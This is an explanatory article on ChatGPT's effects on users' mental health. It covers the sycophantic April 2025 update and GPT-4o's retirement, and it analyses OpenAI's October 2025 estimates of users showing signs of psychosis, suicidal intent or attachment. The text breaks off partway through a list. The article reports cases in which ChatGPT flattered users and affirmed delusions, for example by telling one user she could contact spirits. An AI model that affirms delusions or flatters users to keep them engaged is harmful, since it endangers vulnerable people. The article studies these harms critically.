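When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). The company later said that some of these users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

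Users who selected the restored GPT-4o could still get answers from another model. By the start of October 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason before they answer. That month, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected a model that doesn't reason first, such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

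On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because free users count towards the total but couldn't select GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The Times reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, although OpenAI didn't say whether its percentage referred to daily or weekly users.

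OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own substitutes.

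OpenAI took about a day to withdraw HH after four days of use, but about six months to withdraw GPT-4o after first trying to. By then people had built habits around the model and become attached to it, so removing it also hurt some of them. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Warmth need not bring back the sycophancy, but the same users' preferences had previously been a poor guide to distinguishing one from the other.

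### The warnings nobody posted

A more serious problem had reached OpenAI a month before HH, with much less attention. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They felt that the chatbot understood them better than any person did, and believed it was telling them cosmic secrets. Altman asked some of his senior colleagues to investigate the emails. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this alerted OpenAI to the "new behaviour".

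OpenAI's team for investigating misuse of ChatGPT looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it couldn't tell whether the emails came from a few unusual people or were a sign of a problem affecting many more.

The other signals would have been misleading. A person who believes that ChatGPT has shown them the secret structure of reality will probably give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day, which in an A/B test looks like satisfaction. Even the emails appeared to be praise. The people who complained publicly about HH were well enough to be annoyed by it, while someone in the middle of a delusion is much less likely to report a chatbot that agrees with them.

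The risk was foreseeable. In 2020, OpenAI staff looked into Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, as the app's use boomed during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they relied on their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found it sometimes gave disturbing answers. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In its May 2 post, OpenAI said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

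By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In two of the conversations the paper described, ChatGPT assured a Maine woman with young children that she was able to contact spirits from another dimension, and told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

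The true number is almost certainly higher, since reporters can find only the cases that someone is willing to talk about. But a list of cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot. The careful wording "during conversations with ChatGPT" doesn't imply that ChatGPT caused the crises.

### Did the April update cause these harms?

Accounts of the crises often mention the April update, HH, although the dates rule it out as the origin of some of the best-known evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, explains HH in response to a Times article about users whose conversations with ChatGPT sent them "spiraling". The connection is understandable, because OpenAI admitted that HH was faulty and the faults in the screenshots are the kind that could feed a delusion.

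Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, so HH had no part in his death. The Star's *OpenAI, Altman sued over ChatGPT's role in California teen's suicide* (2025) reports that his parents' lawsuit concerns the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he started using ChatGPT in September 2024 and had told it about suicidal thoughts by late fall. The Times instead says that he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025.

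In their lawsuit, his parents blame older decisions. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o from the start to affirm users' emotions and keep them talking, and that it loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. They say his use rose after the second change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If they are right, the problem was in GPT-4o's basic design and rules, and rolling back to an earlier GPT-4o would not have solved it.

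GG is a more likely cause than HH of many of the other cases, but it can't explain all of them. It had been out for 15 days when Raine died, so it could have made his last two weeks worse, but it didn't start his distress. GG came out on March 27, so at least some of the emails that reached Altman in March must have come before it, unless they all arrived in the last five days of the month.

The best argument for blaming GG comes from a survey of public posts. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners said they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot. Lopez found almost no such accounts before January 2025, then a trickle, then a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. The rise began only days after GG and more than three weeks before HH. The memory update of April 10, another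 possible cause, also came after the rise had begun.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one person's informal search. Users were also sharing prompts meant to produce such personalities, so the trend could have spread without any change in the model. Lopez adds that psychosis was the exception among these users and that many cases seemed harmless, so a surge in awakened chatbots doesn't necessarily mean a surge in crises.

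HH's short time in use is also evidence against it being the main cause. GG was the default for about 126 days in total, and HH for about four days. If the two were equally dangerous per day, HH would account for about 3% of the crises that began under either version. To account for half, it would have to be about 30 times as dangerous per day. That is possible, given how HH answered people who said they had stopped their medication, but no published evidence comes close to showing it.

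HH could still have started a crisis between April 24 and 29, or worsened one already under way. Four days is long enough for someone to stop taking a drug they need, and the consequences could appear weeks after the rollback. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* reports that some people who went through these episodes point to HH, as well as to the memory update. The two updates came two weeks apart, so even a user who remembers the change well may not know which one they noticed. *Mirror Mirror* also counts more than 20 individual lawsuits that now allege ChatGPT harmed users or their families.

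To settle the matter for one person, an investigator would need their dated conversations and a record of which version wrote each reply. For users as a whole, OpenAI could reanalyze its A/B test. Before April 24, some users had HH while others still had GG, and if the company assigned them at random, a difference in later signs of distress would be good evidence about HH. If each group had 100,000 people and one in 1,000 had a crisis, OpenAI would expect about 100 crises in each group, and chance alone would often produce a gap of about 15. A test of that size could easily detect a doubling, but not a 10% rise. OpenAI's two accounts of the rollback contain no such comparison, and in April 2025 the company wasn't yet looking for the signs of distress it would need to count.

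## How OpenAI counted users in crisis in October 2025

In March 2025, when Altman received the strange emails, OpenAI was about to publish its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. The researchers had looked for affection, loneliness and dependence, so they didn't estimate how many users were psychotic or suicidal. But they explained their methods in detail, which OpenAI didn't do for its crisis estimates seven months later. The March study is the best available guide to how the company derives statistics from private conversations.

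### The March study of emotional use

Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, prompted OpenAI to study how such a chatbot affects people. When the feature was demonstrated in a May 2024 livestream, the voice sounded so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on the study. OpenAI analyzed conversations and surveyed users, and MIT led a randomized trial.

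*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote jointly with MIT, reports that the conversation analysis covered nearly 40 million "interactions". This number seems to refer to the 36 million classifier labels from Phang and colleagues, around a dozen per conversation, rather than conversations.

Phang and colleagues compared two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day of the study became a "power user" and stayed in that group. The control group was a random sample of the feature's users.

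The 25 classifiers worked in two stages. Five broad ones checked a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence on the model. If one of these came back positive, the researchers ran the narrower classifiers linked to it, which checked, for example, whether the user was seeking support or seemed distressed when the chatbot was unavailable. This saved a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. But if the broad classifiers missed a conversation, the narrow ones did not check it.

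In the standard version, a conversation counted as showing a sign if any message in it did. Phang and colleagues warn that this can produce too many false positives in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 1% of ten-message conversations, but almost 10% of 100-message conversations. For the platform data, the researchers gave the language model each whole conversation in one query, so the problem may have been smaller there.

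The researchers had checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples. About 400 users who had answered the survey and spoken mostly English provided a better check. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is good evidence that the classifiers can distinguish a more attached group from a less attached one, but it doesn't show how many individual labels were wrong.

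The main finding was that a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed flat or fell, while a few people's rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

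The survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. People chose whether to respond. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so someone who talked to ChatGPT only on their phone would not have seen the questions.

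### The month-long trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished received $100 each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

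People who used ChatGPT more each day did worse on all four measures, though the researchers had expected the voice to matter most. For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank as daily use increased. The Times left out this difference when it summarized the result as "Voice mode didn't make a difference."

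The link with heavy use is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Long conversations may have made people withdraw, or people who were already withdrawing may have had more time to talk. Participants who started with less social contact did use the chatbot slightly more. The correlation between total use and the change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people.

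The trial also had no control group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were a little less lonely after four weeks and socialized a little less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A bigger limitation for understanding the later crises is that the participants used ChatGPT so little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Many of the people in the Times's cases talked to it for hours every day, so the trial couldn't have shown the effects of use that heavy.

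Some of the safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the company didn't act on the suggestion until months later. The critics' doubts about cause and effect were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is a minor change that is easy to remove, so it didn't need strong proof.

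The study gave OpenAI a good reason to look beyond platform-wide averages. The company needed to count the users in crisis, and it had not yet counted those with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

### The October estimates

OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users were in crisis on October 27, 2025, its first such figures according to WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025). They appeared in a post mostly about an update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI said had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

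| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | Not published |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Not published | Unknown | 0.05% |
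| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI's post contains only the percentages. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that the figure of 800 million weekly users came from Altman. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used the same figure to calculate the numbers of people in the table. Rounding alone makes these numbers imprecise, since 0.07% could be anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people.

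OpenAI defined its suicide figures for users and messages differently. The user figure, 0.15%, covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The message figure, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and ideation, which means thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it. Someone who writes that they are a burden to everyone might therefore add to the message figure but not the user figure. OpenAI didn't publish the share of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts. That share is probably higher than 0.15%, and it can't be lower if OpenAI applied the definitions consistently.

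The difference matters when anyone combines the figures. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is one-seventh of the share of users, so the average flagged user has a number of flagged messages equal to one-seventh of a typical user's weekly total. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, a figure chosen for illustration, that is five flagged messages per flagged user, though rounding could make it anything from about two to eight. The same calculation gives seven for emotional attachment. It gives nearly 12 for suicide, but that result is meaningless because some of those messages come from people the user figure leaves out.

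Press reports sometimes mixed up the units as well. heise online's *ChatGPT* treated 0.15% as a share of conversations and so reported 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm a week. The 1.2 million are people, some of whom surely had more than one such conversation. The article also took the 0.05% to be a smaller group with concrete suicidal intentions, but the 0.05% figure is defined more broadly than the 0.15% figure.

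### Why the figures don't add up to a total

The categories overlap. OpenAI notes, for example, that the same person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. If nobody belonged to more than one category, the total would be the sum of the three user figures, 0.37%, or just under 3 million people. If everyone with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning were also emotionally attached, the total would be 1.2 million. OpenAI has published nothing that narrows this range.

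The weekly estimate of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can't be converted into a yearly figure without knowing how many of one week's users had already appeared in an earlier week. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs all year, and about 29 million (560,000 times 52) if an entirely new set of people showed them every week. A psychotic episode can easily last longer than a week, so some people must be counted more than once in the 29 million.

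Applying the 2025 percentages to ChatGPT's current number of users is unreliable because the percentages have probably changed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the user base has become more global and diverse, and people use ChatGPT more often than before. Suppose ChatGPT gained 200 million users and only 0.02% of the new users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The total would rise from 560,000 to 600,000, and the share would fall to 0.06%. Multiplying the old share by a billion users would give 700,000.

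More frequent use, by contrast, could raise the weekly share without anyone becoming more ill, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day has at least seven chances a week to show a sign, compared with one for someone who opens it weekly. The model's behaviour can matter too, since a chatbot that encourages a delusion may draw out many more messages about it than one that gently disagrees.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its method

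OpenAI first wrote taxonomies, guides that define sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. The mental health taxonomy focuses on psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as isolated delusions. OpenAI left out depression because its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases. Someone with severe depression who never mentions suicide might therefore appear in none of the figures, so the 0.07% is far from a count of all mentally ill users.

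For emotional reliance, the taxonomy separates healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It isn't clear that everyone in the 0.15% meets that description, because the published wording is "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and a person can be more attached than most without such harm.

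OpenAI then had outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies. More than 170 clinicians contributed to this work, drawn from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the model's replies, and gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't list checking the flagged users among their tasks. Clinicians can agree that a definition of mania is sensible without knowing whether an automated system applies it correctly, so their approval of the definitions is weak evidence that the count is accurate.

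The figures come from what the Times calls a statistical sample of conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report there that the team of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analyzed the sample after GPT-5's release in August 2025. OpenAI refers only to "current production traffic" and an "initial analysis".

In a footnote to the post about the trade-off between precision and recall, OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. This is sensible for a safety system, where missing someone in danger is usually worse than checking on someone who is fine. But every false positive also inflates a count of users in crisis unless someone subtracts it afterwards.

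### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, might have been the place for technical details. It has test scores for the model's replies, but nothing about how OpenAI measured prevalence. Between them, the two documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the estimates:

- Sample size. In a random sample of 100,000 users, 0.07% is 70 people, and chance alone could plausibly make the true figure anything from about 0.054% to 0.086%. That is roughly 430,000 to 690,000 people. With a million users in the sample, the range would be little wider than the rounding.
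- Error ranges. OpenAI gives none, although it warns that its estimates "may change materially".
- The accuracy of the detector. OpenAI discusses precision and recall in general but gives no value for either, for any of the categories.
- Dates. The default model changed on October 3, so it matters whether the sample came from before or after the update.
- Languages. The March study covered only English. If the October sample covered every language but the detector worked best in English, OpenAI would have missed more people elsewhere.
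- Excluded users. The March study left out people who said they were under 18. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did so again, or whether it included business accounts and people who use ChatGPT without logging in.
- What counts as a message. If the total includes ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages, it is about twice as large, and the same number of worrying user messages makes up half the share.

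It is also unclear how OpenAI used conversations to estimate the number of users. Suppose a person has 20 conversations in a week and shows signs of mania in one. If the sample includes only one of the 20, chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of missing the signs. A sample of conversations also overrepresents heavy users. OpenAI could avoid both problems by sampling users and automatically reading all their conversations from the week, or it could correct for them, but it doesn't say whether it did either.

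Even a whole week's conversations may be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that signs of risk can be subtle and can emerge across separate conversations that each look harmless. It describes new "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant context from one conversation to another. If OpenAI's 2025 detection system assessed each conversation separately, it would have missed some people whose risk showed only across several. This would matter less for the suicide figure, which counts only explicit signs.

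### How much false alarms could change the count

If we assume values for the detector's recall and specificity, we can work out what the 0.07% might mean. Both values here apply to users over a whole week, not to single messages.

The flagged users consist of correct flags and false alarms. If *p* is the true share of users with signs, then

flagged share = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

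Rearranging this to find *p* gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the detector flags 0.07% of users and has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. The true prevalence is then (0.0007 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.0006 / 0.7999, or about 0.075%, slightly more than the flagged share. If the specificity is 99.95% instead, the numerator falls to 0.0002 and the true prevalence to about 0.025%.

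The table applies this to 800 million users, of whom the detector flags 560,000.

| Specificity | False alarms | Correct flags | Precision | True prevalence | People with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 560,000 | 100% | 0.0875% | 700,000 |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 480,000 | 86% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 160,000 | 29% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.93% | 560,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

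Lowering the detector's specificity from 99.99% to 99.95% adds only four false alarms per 10,000 healthy users, but it cuts the estimate by two-thirds. If OpenAI ran an ordinary test of each detector on 1,000 conversations without signs of a crisis, it would probably see no false alarms from either.

The last row is a lower limit. If 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed 0.07%.

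Poor recall lowers the estimate. With a specificity of 99.99% and a recall of only 40%, the true prevalence would be about 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. A detector with false alarms can therefore still underestimate the total if it misses more people than it wrongly flags. With a recall of 80% and a specificity of about 99.986%, the two errors cancel out, and the flagged share equals the true prevalence.

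OpenAI does not say whether it made such a correction. If it did, the 0.07% is already its estimate of the true prevalence and the table doesn't apply. Its phrase "possible signs" could describe either a corrected or an uncorrected figure.

The suicide and attachment figures are less sensitive to the same assumptions because they are larger. With 0.15% of users flagged and a recall of 80%, a specificity of 99.99% implies a true prevalence of about 0.175%, and 99.95% implies about 0.125%. The estimated number of people falls from 1.4 million to 1 million, a smaller change than the threefold one for psychosis. Explicit statements about suicide are probably also easier to recognize than psychosis, although fiction and worried questions about a friend could still cause false positives.

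Heavy users make the problem worse if one flagged message is enough to flag a person. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Someone who sends 35 messages a week has a 0.035% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. The March study found more emotional signs among heavy users, but a detector like this would find more signs among them even if they were no different from other users. Phang and colleagues reran part of their analysis to adjust for the length of conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did anything similar in October.

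False alarms are another reason not to add up the weekly counts. At a specificity of 99.95%, a healthy person has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm in one week. If the errors were random, the chance of at least one over a year would be about 2.6%, which is around 20 million people out of 800 million users. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist whose narrator hears voices. The yearly total would therefore be lower, but it would still reflect the detector's errors more than users' health.

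Even a perfect detector would find only the signs described in OpenAI's taxonomy. Someone can show possible signs of mania in a conversation without having the illness, and a very ill person may use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet. The formula corrects for mistakes in applying OpenAI's definitions, but not for differences between those definitions and a diagnosis.

The 0.07% figure is best taken as a rough indication that hundreds of thousands of people a week show signs that OpenAI considers worrying. With a recall of 80%, almost nine in ten flags would have to be wrong for the true number to be below 80,000. That isn't impossible for such a rare sign, but if OpenAI had found that many errors, it would have had good reason to mention them, since they would have made the problem look much smaller.

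### How OpenAI could settle the question

OpenAI could estimate the true prevalence without measuring specificity directly. Clinicians could read a random sample of flagged cases and count how many are real, which gives the precision. The true prevalence is the flagged share multiplied by the precision and divided by the recall. With a sample of 1,000 flagged cases, they could easily distinguish a precision of 86% from one of 29%. The difficulty is privacy, because someone would have to read some of the most personal conversations on the platform, which OpenAI had avoided in the March study.

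Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are spread among hundreds of millions of unflagged users. If the true prevalence is 0.075% and the detector finds 80% of cases, only about one unflagged user in 6,700 is a missed case. Clinicians would have to read conversations from tens of thousands of these users to find a handful of missed cases. They could save time by reading only conversations flagged by a second, more sensitive detector, but they would still miss anyone both detectors missed.

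A second estimate using the same method would also help, even if the detector is flawed. Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months to a year, to show whether changes to the model had reduced the problem. OpenAI's May 2026 post on sensitive conversations includes test results for the model's replies but no new prevalence figures.

If OpenAI repeated the count, it would probably get the direction of a large change right, but false positives could make the change look much smaller than it was. For example, if the true prevalence of psychosis and mania halved, a detector with 80% recall and 99.99% specificity would show the flagged share falling from 0.07% to 0.04%. With 99.95% specificity and the same recall, the share would fall only to 0.06%. The comparison also works only if OpenAI keeps its detector and definitions the same. The company has warned that its tools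 will evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable, so it would need to run the old method alongside the new one for at least one count.

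## What the estimates can be compared with

Even if OpenAI's estimate is exactly right and 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations with ChatGPT in a single week, the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them would have been ill that week if ChatGPT had never existed. Commentators have mostly assumed an answer, and they have reached quite different conclusions.

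### Three readings of the October figures

OpenAI presents the figures as expected for a huge user base. It wrote that distress is "universally present in human societies", so some conversations will involve it as the number of users grows. Platformer likewise noted that a larger mental health crisis had begun before ChatGPT, and cited the National Alliance on Mental Illness's figure that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness each year. The best argument for this reading is that psychotic illness is already common enough to account for the figures. About 1 in 250 people has a psychotic illness at any given time. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, 3.2 million of them would have one, nearly six times as many as OpenAI estimated.

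Others see a serious problem whatever the cause. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, called the absolute numbers "disturbingly large". Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, told the BBC that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people". OpenAI responded that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people, according to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished.

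This reading doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. An email provider with 800 million users also serves millions of people with psychosis, but ChatGPT replies to them. If it gave a harmful answer to one in 100 of the people in OpenAI's estimate, that would affect 5,600 people a week. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California, added that someone who is mentally at risk may be unable to heed an on-screen warning, so the company can't meet its responsibility by showing one.

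The figures may also understate the risk. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may express distress indirectly, or hide it because of stigma. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes many people with eccentric theories who hold down jobs and seem well. A chatbot that always agrees could lead some of them far from reality without causing anything that looks like an emergency. Neither work was written to dispute OpenAI's count, but both describe people it would miss.

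All three readings could be right. Most of the users OpenAI counted could have been ill before they started using ChatGPT, there could be enough of them to make ChatGPT's replies a public health matter, and many other users in danger could have written nothing that a detector would flag.

### Comparing the psychosis figure with population rates

Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the rate at which people become ill, from prevalence, the share who are ill at a given time, however long ago the illness began. A large meta-analysis in a Lancet journal put the incidence of psychotic disorders at 26.6 cases per 100,000 person-years, or about 27 new cases a year among 100,000 healthy people. Other estimates are as high as 50 per 100,000 person-years.

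| Measure | Rate | Out of 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| New psychotic disorders in a year | 26.6 per 100,000 | 213,000 |
| New psychotic disorders in a week | 0.5 per 100,000 | 4,100 |
| Ongoing psychotic illness at any one time | 0.4% | 3.2 million |
| OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI's figure is about 137 times the expected number of new cases in a week (incidence), but less than a fifth of the expected number of existing cases (prevalence). A writer can therefore make it look alarming or reassuring by choosing which one to compare it with.

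Incidence is the wrong comparison because OpenAI's estimate includes people regardless of when they became ill. In a stable population, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average length of the illness. The two rates in the table imply an average of about 15 years, so nearly everyone who is psychotic this week was already ill last week.

Prevalence is closer, but it includes people whose symptoms are under control and people who are very ill and never mention it to a chatbot. Converting it into a weekly rate of signs in conversation takes another step:

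expected weekly share = prevalence × chance that an ill user shows signs to ChatGPT that week

With a prevalence of 0.4%, existing psychosis would explain the entire 0.07% if 17.5% of users with psychosis showed signs in a given week. For example, half of them might have active symptoms that week, and 35% of that half might reveal the symptoms in a conversation. If only 10% of that half revealed them, existing psychosis would explain 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people. The remaining 400,000 would need another explanation, such as mania without psychosis, false alarms from the detector, or an effect of ChatGPT itself.

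A figure of 17.5% is possible but not obviously right. OpenAI couldn't calculate it from conversations alone, because it would first have to know which users are ill.

The calculation also assumes that psychosis is as common among ChatGPT's users as in the general population, but the true rate could be higher or lower. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so a young user base should include more new cases than the general population, but some people are too ill to use a chatbot. Rates from the countries that psychiatrists have studied most may also fit ChatGPT's users poorly. Raicu quotes an OpenAI post saying that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

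### Comparing the suicide figure with population rates

Surveys of suicidal thoughts usually ask about the past year. Ajmani and colleagues cite 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, which is about 5% of adults. Among Americans aged 18 to 25, the share in 2024 was 12.6%, according to NAMI figures in Platformer.

OpenAI's 0.15% is much lower than these rates, but it covers only one week. A person who was suicidal for two weeks in March counts towards the survey's yearly figure, but could count towards OpenAI's figure only in those two weeks. A lifetime rate is even less comparable, because it includes a 60-year-old who was last suicidal at 19. Multiplying 0.15% by 52 doesn't give a yearly rate, because the same people can appear in many weeks.

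A proper conversion needs to account for how long the thoughts last and how often people reveal them:

expected weekly share = yearly share × (weeks with such thoughts ÷ 52) × chance of revealing them to ChatGPT in such a week

The definitions also have to match. The survey counted people who had seriously considered suicide, while OpenAI's figure counts users who show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, a narrower group. The next table assumes the thoughts or plans are present in four weeks of the year. The 5% comes from the survey, but the 1.5% for planning and both chances are made up to show how much the result depends on them.

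| Yearly share of people | Expected weekly share if half reveal it | Expected weekly share if one in ten reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (serious thoughts) | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| 1.5% (planning) | 0.06% | 0.01% |

Depending on the assumptions, the background rate could account for all of OpenAI's 0.15% or less than a tenth of it. If suicidal periods last eight weeks instead of four, every number in the table doubles. A headline saying that ChatGPT users are more suicidal than the general population, or less suicidal, would therefore depend almost entirely on its writer's guesses.

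### Why people tell a chatbot

The chance that someone reveals a crisis to ChatGPT depends on more than how ill they are. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. Respondents typically said they used AI because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. The researchers see turning to a chatbot as a form of help-seeking, which suggests the person is willing to take some positive step.

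The survey recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and included only people who had used AI in a crisis. It is therefore good evidence about their motives, but it can't show what share of people in crisis tell a chatbot about it.

These motives make the October figures harder to compare across countries and over time. Suppose two countries have equally many suicidal people, but in one of them seeing a therapist costs a week's wages. ChatGPT would probably receive more suicidal messages there. Within one country, OpenAI's figure could also rise while the number of people in crisis stayed the same, if therapists' waiting lists grew or people came to trust ChatGPT more. A rise could even be good news if people who had previously told no one were now telling ChatGPT and getting a helpful answer.

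Not everyone in the October figures was looking for help with their mental health. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* took the 0.07% to mean that 560,000 people a week were turning to ChatGPT for such help. Some surely were, but a person in a manic episode may feel wonderful and want help with a business plan.

The number of people who use chatbots for emotional support is much larger. Ajmani and colleagues cite reports that about 28% of adults have used AI as a personal therapist, and that 49% of Americans with mental health concerns have used it for psychological support. These figures cover anyone who has ever used AI this way, while OpenAI's cover rarer and more serious signs in one week, so the two don't conflict.

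### A survey of friends and family

Alexander tried to estimate a different number, the rate of psychosis that seems linked to AI. Readers of his blog agreed to take a survey without knowing its subject, so people with a story to tell were no more likely to take part. Of the 4,156 who responded, 1.7% said that they or someone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of "AI psychosis".

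Alexander assumed this came to about 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in all. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000. He reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated that figure as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

He also tested the method by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, against true rates of about 0.4% and 1.3%, which shows that people can count their acquaintances reasonably well. The test is less reassuring about psychosis, because a friend may hide a delusion. Respondents may also have overcounted, since a dramatic breakdown is memorable and they may have included someone who wasn't among their 100 closest friends.

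The descriptions of the cases are more informative than the rate. Of the 66 that were clear enough to classify, Alexander judged that six weren't really psychosis (some involved people who treated AI as a romantic partner). He sorted the other 60 into four groups:

- 19 people already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
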